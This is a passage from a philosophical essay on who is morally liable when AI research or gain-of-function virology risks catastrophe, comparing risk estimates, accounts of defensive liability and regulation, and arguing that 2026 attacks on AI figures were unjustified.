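The bomb's builders knew it was meant to kill people, or at least to threaten to, whereas an AI catastrophe would almost certainly be an accident. The risk of igniting the atmosphere is therefore the better comparison for a researcher who might lose control of her system, and the bomb's use is the better one for someone who builds AI for an army.

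The scientists of 1944 also worked for a state at war and under military secrecy. Rotblat had to ask permission to leave and couldn't tell his colleagues why he was going. AI researchers are much freer to quit and to speak. But a single government could have stopped the Manhattan Project, and no one yet has the means to slow every AI company at once.

No one can calculate the risk from AI the way Konopinski and his colleagues calculated the risk of ignition. They knew how the disaster would have to happen and could compare the energy gained with the energy lost. No comparable theory describes how an AI system might escape control, which is partly why informed people give such different estimates. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median answer for extinction or a similar disaster was 5 per cent, more than 16,000 times the threshold in Buck's article. The comparison is rough because the survey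 figure covers all future AI rather than one test, but few projects could honestly claim to have met Compton's supposed standard.

The physicist who checked the air is a poor model for most AI researchers who think their work is safe. He was confident because he had assumed the worst about everything he couldn't measure and found that the air still wouldn't burn. A researcher who relies on tests that her system has passed has weaker grounds for confidence, because the system might behave differently in conditions she didn't test.

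## Gain-of-function scientists as a test case

Virologists who do gain-of-function research resemble the good-faith AI researcher more closely than the bomb's builders do. They alter a virus or other infectious agent so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts, in order to prepare for what nature might produce. They hope to protect the public, they work under official review, and experts disagree enormously about how dangerous their work is.

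### Fifteen years of pauses

In 2011, Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, announced at a conference that his team had created an airborne strain of H5N1 bird flu. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He had submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had submitted a similar one to *Nature*. The US government's biosecurity advisory board wanted both papers to leave out details that would help someone repeat the experiments to do harm. Both eventually came out in 2012.

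The lead authors and 37 colleagues defended the safety of their research. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts that in January 2012 they nonetheless agreed to pause work that would make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. The pause was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year.

The next pause came in October 2014, when the US Department of Health and Human Services stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments on viruses that might cause a pandemic, including SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in December 2017, once it had a framework for deciding which projects to fund, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains.

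A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), in which he blamed the previous administration for lax oversight. The order required agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" immediately and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, then ended its support for such projects in certain foreign countries and suspended the rest, as the University of Maine told its researchers.

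The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and requires an independent body to review projects that might turn into it. Scientists must assess their own proposals and attest to the result in writing. If a scientist finds that her work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, she must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If she breaks the rules, she can lose federal funding for up to five years. Stopping privately funded work would need further legislation.

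Many microbiologists object to the ban. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology thinks the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer would rather pay for safer facilities and better training. Agencies were supposed to start applying the policy in mid-November, but on 24 November the NIH still hadn't issued its own guidance and the projects it had identified remained on hold, according to Harvard Medical School's regulatory updates page, *Immediate*.

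A scientist could have applied for federal funding for the same experiment in 2013, been refused new funding in 2015, applied again in 2018 and been refused in 2026, although the virus was equally dangerous in all four years.

### Two estimates of the same danger

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, strongly support research on dangerous organisms in general. But in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), they argued against creating new viruses that could cause a pandemic. In a passage corrected by *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015), they estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory has a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of killing between 20 million and 1.6 billion people, or between 2,000 and 1.6 million expected deaths a year.

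When Lipsitch presented figures like these at a symposium in December 2014, Fouchier replied that he preferred no numbers to ridiculous ones. The next month he published his own estimate in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, concluding that an infection that spread to other people would happen in his laboratory far less often than once in 33 billion years.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
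|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that someone in the laboratory catches the virus | About 1 in 500 | Below 1 in 1 million |
| Chance that the infection then spreads | 5 to 60 per cent | 0.00025 to 0.003 per cent |
| Yearly chance of a wider outbreak | 0.01 to 0.1 per cent | Below 1 in 33 billion |
| Deaths if it happens | 20 million to 1.6 billion | Far fewer, but no figure |

The two estimates of the yearly chance of an outbreak differ by a factor of more than 30 million. Both start from the same American records of four infections in high-containment laboratories over seven years. Lipsitch and Inglesby divided the four infections by 2,044 years of laboratory work. As Fouchier points out, their range for the chance of further spread describes a pandemic virus spreading unchecked through the general population. To estimate the death toll, they assumed that 24 to 38 per cent of the world would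 catch the virus and that 1 to 60 per cent of those infected would die.

Fouchier points out that none of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he begins with a rate of less than one infection per 70,000 person-years of work. He assumes that his laboratory's airtight cabinets, trained staff and other precautions make an infection at least ten times less likely. He then cuts the risk by 65 per cent because the staff are vaccinated, and by 80 per cent of the remainder because anyone exposed gets antiviral drugs. For the chance of further spread, he divides the other side's range by 100 because vaccinated and treated people shed less virus, by another 100 because an exposed worker goes into quarantine, and by two because the virus is adapted to ferrets. He also thinks a death rate of 60 per cent is unrealistic, since doctors mostly record the severe cases of H5N1.

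He is right that an average over all sorts of laboratories is a poor guide to the risk in a very careful one. But nobody has measured how well each precaution works, as he acknowledges, and the tenfold reduction is his own assumption. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, object that having no recorded infections doesn't show that the risk is near zero. By the usual rule of thumb, if no infections occur in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 2,044, or about 1 in 680, which is not much lower than the rate they had used. They add that people have caught viruses accidentally in high-containment laboratories in several other countries, and that laboratories commonly fail to report infections.

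Fouchier's method also depends on the precautions failing independently. Drugs and quarantine both work only if somebody notices that a worker has been exposed. If one infection in ten went unnoticed, quarantine would reduce the spread about ninefold, not a hundredfold, and the same unnoticed workers would also get no drugs.

Fouchier declares that he works in this field with public funding and holds a related patent, and his critics were campaigning for a moratorium. These interests are a reason to check both sides' assumptions, but they don't tell us whose are better.

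### Permissible on one estimate, reckless on the other

Imagine a virologist who does gain-of-function research in an excellent laboratory, has every approval she needs, follows every rule and trusts the lower figure.

If the lower figure is right, her work is easy to justify. Even if an outbreak would kill 1.6 billion people, Fouchier's estimate implies about one expected death every twenty years, and a small improvement in vaccines would save more lives. If she accepted the higher estimate, she would be knowingly imposing at least 2,000 expected deaths a year. Continuing would be reckless unless the work saved more lives than that and nothing safer could do the same.

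The last condition matters because many of the benefits might be available in other ways. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani 2014) takes the condition from the Nuremberg Code, which permits experiments that endanger human life only if safer means could not achieve the same benefits. The ethical analysis *Gain-of-Function Research* notes that the code was meant to protect the subjects of medical experiments, but Lipsitch and his co-authors think its reasoning also covers research that endangers outsiders. On that reasoning, only the benefits beyond those of safer research count in the virologist's favour, as with risky AI projects.

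Fouchier instead compares the laboratory risk with the risk of a natural pandemic. Influenza pandemics have occurred about every thirty years over the past century, so the next one is much more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. This shows how valuable it would be to prevent a natural pandemic, but not that these experiments would prevent one. Any risk from the laboratory also adds to the natural risk.

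She also can't just choose the lower figure and ignore the other. Suppose she is 99.9 per cent sure that Fouchier is right and gives Lipsitch and Inglesby a 0.1 per cent chance. Her own beliefs then imply between 2 and 1,600 expected deaths a year, nearly all from the estimate she rejects. To bring the number close to Fouchier's, she would have to be even closer to certain that his critics were wrong, and she can't justify that when experts disagree about quantities no one has measured. Her work might still be justified, but she would have to show that its benefits were substantial.

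### Is it a defence to have followed the rules?

She might reply that the reviewers accepted the risk, so nobody can hold it against her. Their approval is some evidence that the work is safe enough, because they may notice things she missed. It also means that she didn't decide alone to endanger everybody else, whereas the lesser-evil researcher usually does.

But under the 2026 policy, the independent reviewers depend on an assessment of risks and benefits written by the scientist and a committee at her own institution. Their approval adds little to her own opinion if she included only the lower estimate, but it counts for much more if she gave them both estimates and her reasons for preferring one. Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020), in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, want the government to publish its reviews in advance and to require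 senior officials to sign off on approvals. Critics could then point out a missing estimate before the experiments began.

One government's approval also can't waive the rights of people in other countries, who would die in a pandemic too. And in American tort law, obeying a safety regulation is evidence of reasonable care but usually doesn't prove it.

The rules have also changed four times since 2012, partly for political reasons. Banning an experiment or lifting the ban doesn't change how dangerous the experiment is. Following the rules is good evidence about a scientist's character, but weaker evidence about the safety of her work.

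### The four accounts applied to the virologist

As with the four AI researchers, suppose that the worst will happen: the virus will escape and kill a great many people unless someone closes her laboratory.

On the responsibility account, her good record makes it harder for her to escape liability. On Burri's test, work that requires precautions is foreseeably risky, and a scientist who gets vaccinated, handles the virus in airtight cabinets and accepts quarantine can't claim she was unaware of the danger. Fouchier's lower figure doesn't help her either, because most of his reductions come from precautions. She is like Driver, not Caller, and her wish to protect the public helps her no more than it helps McMahan's ambulance driver.

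Compliance helps her most on the culpability account. If she considered both estimates honestly and came to trust the lower one, she isn't to blame and so isn't liable. If she trusts it because it lets her carry on working, the earlier questions about culpable ignorance arise again, and a review board's certificate doesn't settle them. She can't claim she never came across the higher estimate, because both sides published in the same journal.

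On Quong's account, her liability depends on what her evidence supports, not on which figure she believes. Her evidence includes the critics' article, which she has the training to understand. If the evidence as a whole makes the risk very small, her work may pass his practice test, as careful driving does, and she isn't liable. If it doesn't, she is liable, like his speeding driver, however sincere she is. So her liability could depend on the dispute between the experts, and she might not be able to tell whether she is liable.

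Thomson would hold the virologist liable whether or not she followed the rules. Because a virus makes no choices, the virologist cannot argue, as an AI researcher might, that her creation's decisions come between her and the victims.

Frowe's possible exception for paramedics might cover the virologist too, because governments pay scientists to prepare for pandemics. But almost everyone wants ambulances, whereas experts and governments disagree about whether anyone should do this research.

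A technician on her staff who has unknowingly caught the virus is a threat to everyone he meets, though he may be no more to blame than the Falling Person. Quarantining him is a defensive harm, but he agreed to it in advance by taking a job at a laboratory with that policy, so he has little to complain about on any of the accounts. Within the laboratory, the quarantine rule also creates the common understanding that Burri's fairness conditions require. An AI company could do something similar by telling its staff when they join that their project will close, without compensation, if certain dangers appear.

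### The scientists who gave up on mirror bacteria

Some biologists have gone further than a pause. The molecules of all known life come in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Mirror bacteria, made of the reversed molecules, don't exist, but a few scientists were working towards them. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in Science that such bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that nobody should create them without strong evidence that they would be safe. Some of the 38 had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves. They doubted at first that the danger was serious, but changed their minds after reviewing it and gave up the goal.

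The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria did so when they thought such bacteria were probably at least a decade away, and before any law required them to act. In July 2026, 19 months after the warning, a US government policy classed creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which made it ineligible for federal money.

Their decision changes what someone who continued could claim, mainly because it is evidence that the work is dangerous. People are not usually biased towards concluding that their own project is too dangerous. A biologist who still wanted to make mirror bacteria would need to explain what these colleagues had got wrong. The influenza pause of 2012 is much weaker evidence of danger, because the scientists who paused said throughout that their work was safe.

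The mirror-bacteria case also weakens the argument that somebody else will do the work anyway, because it shows that a small field can stop by agreement, at least for a time. On Frowe's account, it matters that stopping didn't ruin the scientists. They didn't ask anyone to give up research on individual mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines, so they still had related work to do. Someone with an alternative like that has had a reasonable opportunity not to endanger people.

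But stopping was unusually easy for the mirror-bacteria scientists, because the benefits of the work were remote, few laboratories were competing, and no company's income depended on success. A virologist can say that giving up her experiments might lead to more deaths in the next natural pandemic, as ASM fears. She may be right, so those scientists' choice doesn't show that she should stop too. It does suggest that she should review the danger as they did and be prepared to change her mind.

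The same is true of AI researchers, although a frontier company has many more rivals and far more money at stake. A researcher who continues only because others won't stop has good reason to support an agreement that would make everyone stop. If she opposes an agreement that would work, her rivals are probably not her real reason for continuing.

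## The verdicts compared, and what follows from them

If an agreement made every AI company stop, nobody would have to judge individual researchers. Without one, those judgments are still needed, and the accounts of liability imply conflicting verdicts about the same people. The table lists these verdicts, still assuming that the work will cause a catastrophe unless somebody stops it.

| | Responsibility | Culpability | Causal (Thomson) | Frowe | Moral status (Quong) |
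|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-founded researcher | Liable if she knew such work was risky | Not liable: she isn't to blame | Liable: she will kill people | Liable if she knew such work was risky | Not liable: her evidence permits the work |
| Unfounded researcher | Liable if it is enough that she should have seen the danger | Not liable if she was merely negligent | Liable: she will kill people | Probably liable: she had a fair chance to avoid it | Liable: her evidence doesn't permit the work |
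| Risk-accepting researcher | Liable: she knew the risk | Liable if the risk was unjustifiable | Liable: she will kill people | Liable: she could have done other work | Liable if the risk was unjustifiable |
| Lesser-evil researcher | Liable: she knew the danger and was wrong about the others | Not liable if she honestly feared worse | Liable: she will kill people | Liable unless quitting was too great a burden | Not liable if her evidence supported her fear |
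| The firm | Liable if it is an agent, since it knew the risk | Liable if it is an agent and at fault | Liable if it can violate rights | Liable if it is an agent, since it could have stopped | Liable if it is an agent and its combined evidence doesn't permit the work |

A researcher who takes a risk that her own evidence shows isn't worth taking is liable on all five accounts, although Arneson would excuse her if she had thought hard about the ethics and got it wrong. A researcher who could not have known of any danger is liable only on Thomson's account, and only because her work is in fact going to kill people.

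Most of the disputed verdicts each depend on a single fact. If the well-founded researcher's evidence left a danger worth guarding against, she is like Driver, and both McMahan and Frowe would hold her liable. The culpability account's verdict on the unfounded researcher depends on why she misread the evidence. The risk-accepting researcher is liable on the culpability and moral status accounts unless the expected benefits were large enough to justify the risk.

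What the other developers would really have done matters most for the lesser-evil researcher. If they would have done something worse, she is justified given all the facts, and McMahan and Frowe both think such a justification defeats liability. Quong would instead look at her evidence, and Ferzan would ask whether she was to blame for acting on her fear. The verdict on the firm depends almost entirely on whether a company can be a moral agent.

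Some of these facts are much easier to establish than others. A company's records could show an inspector which test results a researcher had received, but probably not whether she ignored them out of wishful thinking. The culpability account may therefore be the hardest to apply, even if it is the fairest.

### Complaint, compensation and resistance

Suppose a government closes the project in time. If a researcher is liable, she has no complaint about the closure and no claim to compensation. She may not resist, and nobody may help her resist. If she isn't liable, the government may still close the project as the lesser evil, but she can ask it to compensate her. Her claim is strongest for things that belong to her, such as equipment she paid for, and weaker for a salary that depended on dangerous work.

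May a researcher who isn't liable also fight the closure? Philosophers disagree about a similar question in a version of the trolley case discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Engineer is about to save five people by diverting the trolley towards Workman, who could stop her by blowing up the switch and killing her. Steinhoff thinks Workman may do so even though the five will die. Quong thinks he may kill her, at least when doing so doesn't prevent the rescue. McMahan thinks he may not kill her but may jam the switch by some harmless means, and Frowe thinks he may not do even that.

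Workman would be defending his life, whereas the researcher could save her work only by keeping a lethal system running. It is hard to see how any view of Workman could permit her to do that, so whether she is liable makes little practical difference to whether she may resist. A lawyer may still help her contest the order, since the court might find that the system was never dangerous.

Liability does matter for compensation, but a government could pay everyone without settling who is liable. Staff would then have less reason to hide alarming results, and officials wouldn't have to guess what anyone had been thinking. But reckless people would be paid too. A sensible compromise might be to pay by default and refuse only those whom a court has found to have concealed or knowingly ignored a serious danger.

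On some views, even a liable researcher can complain about needless harm. Firth and Quong think that people responsible for unjust threats keep a humanitarian right not to suffer serious harm when others can spare them with little sacrifice. On their view, no one can forfeit this right, so if switching off the computers would stop the threat, officials who also seriously injured the researcher would wrong her, even if she had built the system recklessly.

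### Does good faith reduce what she must bear?

McMahan, Bazargan and Rodin think that the less culpable someone is, the less harm she is liable to. Quong disagrees, using two pairs of cases. In Muggings, Dave and Eric are each about to mug somebody with the same violence. Dave has no excuse, but other people have mildly coerced Eric. In Assaults, Frank and Gary are each about to attack a man in a bar. Gary is sober, but Frank is slightly drunk because his friends spiked his drinks. Quong finds it implausible that any amount of force would be proportionate against Dave but not Eric, or against Gary but not Frank. He concludes that the limit on proportionate force depends on the importance of the right under threat.

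These judgements seem right, but mild coercion and three drinks reduce a person's blame only a little, so the limit might fall by too little for anyone to notice. A careful researcher has a much better excuse than Eric or Frank, so the cases don't show that complete innocence makes no difference.

When the threat is a catastrophe, the dispute hardly affects what a government may do. The right not to be killed is so important that losing a job is well within the limit on either view. The dispute matters more when the threat is smaller. Suppose a project is about to expose the medical records of two hundred people, and the only way to prevent this is to delete three years of a researcher's work. McMahan could say that deleting it is proportionate if she ignored warnings but not if she took every care. For Quong, if she is liable at all, the limit depends only on the importance of the patients'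 rights.

Liability may also depend on how the harm comes about. The Encyclopedia describes Anthony, a careless hiker who sends rocks tumbling towards Violet. Anish carelessly and wrongly concludes that Vania has pushed a boulder at someone, and he shoves her into its path to stop it. Violet and Vania face equal injuries, but if it is worse to use an innocent person than to injure one by accident, Anish may be liable to more harm than Anthony.

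An honest researcher whose system escapes her control is like Anthony. A company that secretly released a dangerous system to see how the public would cope would be more like Anish.

Good faith could also affect how gently a defender should act, even if it doesn't affect the limit on harm. Suppose Victim can save his own life either by pushing Villain off a ledge, which would break Villain's leg, or by jumping off it, which would break his own arm. Many people think he may push Villain, although a broken leg is worse. The usual explanation is that harm to a liable person counts for less when we compare the options. If it counted for more when the person was less to blame, the public should spend more to protect a careful researcher than a reckless one. It might, for example, pay for a slower closure that gave her time to find another job.

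### Who should pay first?

If several people are liable and the harm can't be shared among them, McMahan would put it on the most responsible. But the amount of harm matters too. In an example that the Encyclopedia adapts from Patrick Tomlin, two equally culpable people, Attacker and Villain, threaten Victim. Victim can disable Attacker with 10 units of harm or Villain with 20, and disabling either would scare off the other. It seems clear that Victim should disable Attacker.

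Both considerations usually favour making the firm pay before its staff. The firm probably knew more about the danger than most of its employees did, and it can spread the cost among many people. If closing a project costs 100 million dollars, an equal split among 500 employees would cost each of them 200,000 dollars, which would ruin some of them, while an equal split among a million shareholders would cost each of them 100 dollars.

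Defensive harm should fall first on the firm, then on the executives who chose to go ahead, then on the senior researchers who understood the danger, and last on the junior staff. Even if the firm is not an agent, its money can be the first target, because its owners took a financial risk.

This order shouldn't be rigid. If a junior engineer could shut down the system by typing a password, she should type it, even though her managers are far more responsible for the danger. Typing it would be almost no burden to her, and refusing could make her responsible for whatever the system did next.

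### Measures that need no finding of liability

A government can license AI developers, inspect their laboratories, require tests before release and make companies report accidents without deciding who is liable, just as a building code restricts careful and careless builders alike without accusing any of them of wrongdoing. Such rules apply before anyone poses a threat, and people have no general right to run dangerous projects as they please. A government can also halt research temporarily, with the researchers on full pay, without finding anyone liable. Closing a project permanently can be justified as the lesser evil if the danger is serious enough.

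Harsher measures need more justification. A government that refused compensation on the ground that a researcher had lost her rights would have to show that she was liable. Punishment requires guilt, which is different from liability, and only a court should decide whether she is guilty.

Regulation also works when no regulator can know in advance whether the catastrophe will happen. The verdicts in the table assume that it will, but a rule about testing can be reasonable because of the risk alone.

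### If the researcher endangers no one

If a researcher's project is in fact harmless, someone who attacks her in the sincere belief that it will kill everyone is in the same position as Resident, who lunged at a harmless visitor. The attacker is liable on the responsibility account because she knowingly chose to use force, which is dangerous. She is also liable on the moral status account because she treats the researcher as having lost a right that the researcher still has.

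Thomson and Frowe would hold the attacker liable too. On the culpability account, she would not be liable if her mistake were blameless, but that would be difficult to show. Resident had moments to decide whether a killer was at his door, whereas someone who seeks out a researcher has time to check her beliefs, ask other people and call off the attack. The researcher may defend herself, the police may help her, and the attacker may not fight back.

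Excellent evidence wouldn't help the attacker. In *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense* (Bolinger 2020), an extraordinarily reliable source tells a dignitary that a man called Alishan is an assassin. When he comes to shake her hand, she tasers him, but the source was wrong. Most people think she wrongs Alishan, although she isn't to blame. Many philosophers add that she is liable to defensive harm and owes him an apology and compensation.

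Bolinger contrasts this with Stalker, in which Alex follows a woman home at night and rushes at her in an alley, meaning only to frighten her. She tasers him, and most people think he has no complaint. Bolinger explains the difference by asking how a society should share the risks of mistaken self-defence. If everyone relied on their own judgement, people quick to use force would be safer than cautious people, and the mistakes would fall mostly on groups that others already distrust.

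Bolinger thinks justice requires a shared norm that marks certain behaviour as a signal of aggression. Defenders must usually be able to tell whether the norm allows them to act, and other people must be able to predict and avoid what will make them look dangerous. Alex could easily have avoided chasing a woman down an alley, whereas Alishan could do nothing about what the dignitary's source had told her. Bolinger, who now publishes as Renée Jørgensen, returned to the subject in her book *Rewriting Rights* (2025).

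An AI researcher is like Alishan, because going to work at a laboratory isn't a signal of aggression and she can't prevent a stranger from reading a frightening forecast. The stranger's evidence is also far weaker than the dignitary's, because forecasts about AI as a whole don't show that a particular researcher's project is dangerous.

Some researchers have warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Warning people about a danger is the opposite of threatening them, so an attacker could not justifiably claim that these researchers had advertised themselves as threats. If researchers lost their protection by giving warnings, they would have a strong reason to keep quiet.

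Clark (2025), in *Mistaken Defense and the Unbundling of Rights*, distinguishes losing a right from losing the "perks" that usually come with it, such as standing to complain or a claim to compensation. On his view, someone who bluffs with an unloaded gun keeps her right not to be harmed but loses those perks, along with permission to fight back and the help of third parties. So if a company pretended to have a lethal system, a regulator who believed the bluff and closed it down would infringe the company's rights but owe it nothing. An honest researcher has done nothing to cause such a mistake, so she keeps her rights and their perks.

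Bolinger's norm could also apply to companies if the law specified in advance which test results require a halt. A company that carried on after such a result could hardly complain if inspectors closed it and later found that the system had been safe. The rule would authorise only the inspectors to act.

### Why liability does not justify violence

Even if the danger is real and a researcher is liable on every account, it would still be wrong to attack her. On McMahan's and Frowe's views, people are liable only to harm that can help to avert the threat. Hurting one researcher would not help, because her colleagues, her company's computers and its models would remain. She may be liable to have her project closed and still have a full right against violence.

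Some philosophers think that a person facing certain death may fight back to defend his honour or to protest, even when fighting can't save him. The Encyclopedia's example is a man surrounded by villains who are about to kill him. Someone who goes looking for researchers who wish her no harm is in a very different situation, and she has many other ways to protest.

Violence would be unnecessary too, since people can campaign, vote, sue and report what they know to regulators. These methods are slow and may fail, but unlike an attack, they can reach every company at once. Kieran Oberman argues that harm is unnecessary if the defender could do at least as much good in a less harmful way, even by saving different people. If he is right, an attacker would have to show both that nothing else would have stopped a particular project and that she couldn't have reduced the danger as much by lawful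 means elsewhere.

She also cannot create the emergency herself. The Encyclopedia describes a victim who destroys his Taser so that shooting his attacker becomes the only way to survive. He seems unlikely to meet the necessity condition, and someone who ignored every peaceful option until she decided it was too late would have a similar problem.

A more troubling argument for violence is based on expected value. If an attack had a one in a million chance of preventing the deaths of 8 billion people, it would save 8,000 lives on average. But attacks could also increase the danger by making companies more secretive or discrediting people who campaign for regulation. If an attack also had a two in a million chance of causing those deaths, it would lead to a net loss of 8,000 lives on average. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to know which is larger.

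The arithmetic could also justify almost any attacker. A person who sincerely believed that AI was about to cure most diseases could use it to defend attacking the campaigners who want to slow AI down, although that person and a sincere attacker of AI researchers could not both be right.

Attacks on researchers endanger people nobody thinks are liable, such as cleaners, security guards, neighbours and children. Injuring them would need a lesser-evil justification, which an attack with no real prospect of averting the threat doesn't have.

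### The attacks of 2026

People have attacked or threatened others over AI, though rarely. In *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, McCabe (2026) identifies two attacks in April 2026 that fit the think tank's definition of terrorism. Neither killed anyone, and the researchers found no link between them and no organisation behind them. Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026) summarises the findings in Portuguese.

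On 6 April, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of a city councillor in Indianapolis while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside. A note read "NO DATA CENTERS". The councillor had supported a new data centre that residents opposed because of the water and energy it would use and the pollution it might cause. By late October, the police had not arrested anyone. It is hard to see how supporting a building project could make a councillor liable to any violence, and his son was plainly not liable to anything.

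On 10 April, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Security guards put out the fire and nobody was hurt, according to Thubron's *Sam Altman's San Francisco home targeted by Molotov cocktail and gunfire*. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's offices, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. Exame reports that he has pleaded not guilty to federal and state charges, including two counts of attempted murder. At a July court appearance, the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing and more came out about the man's mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

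Two days after the firebombing, someone in a passing car appeared to fire a shot at the house. Thubron reports that police booked two people for negligent discharge of a firearm, a charge that doesn't allege a deliberate attack. In September, protesters ransacked an AI laboratory and left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres (Wilkins 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*).

Groups that campaign against advanced AI condemned the firebombing of Sam Altman's home. PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful systems, wished Altman and his family safety and peace and said that "violence against anyone is antithetical to everything we stand for" (The Decoder, *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home*, 2026). The accused had warned online that AI could wipe out humanity and had joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years earlier. The group said he had posted 34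 messages there, received a warning for one of them and had no other involvement.

Stop AI, another protest group, said "We do not condone any violence whatsoever", as quoted in The Zambian Observer's *A flaming Molotov cocktail hits OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*. Altman himself called the public's fear of AI justified and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home* (2026). People were already using lawful means. The newspaper also reports that politicians in California and other states have been passing AI safety laws, and that families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths they blame on chatbots.

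PauseAI also warned that people with legitimate concerns are more likely to act alone and without support if they have no peaceful way to raise them. That gives governments and companies a practical reason to listen to their critics, though a refusal to listen wouldn't excuse an attacker.
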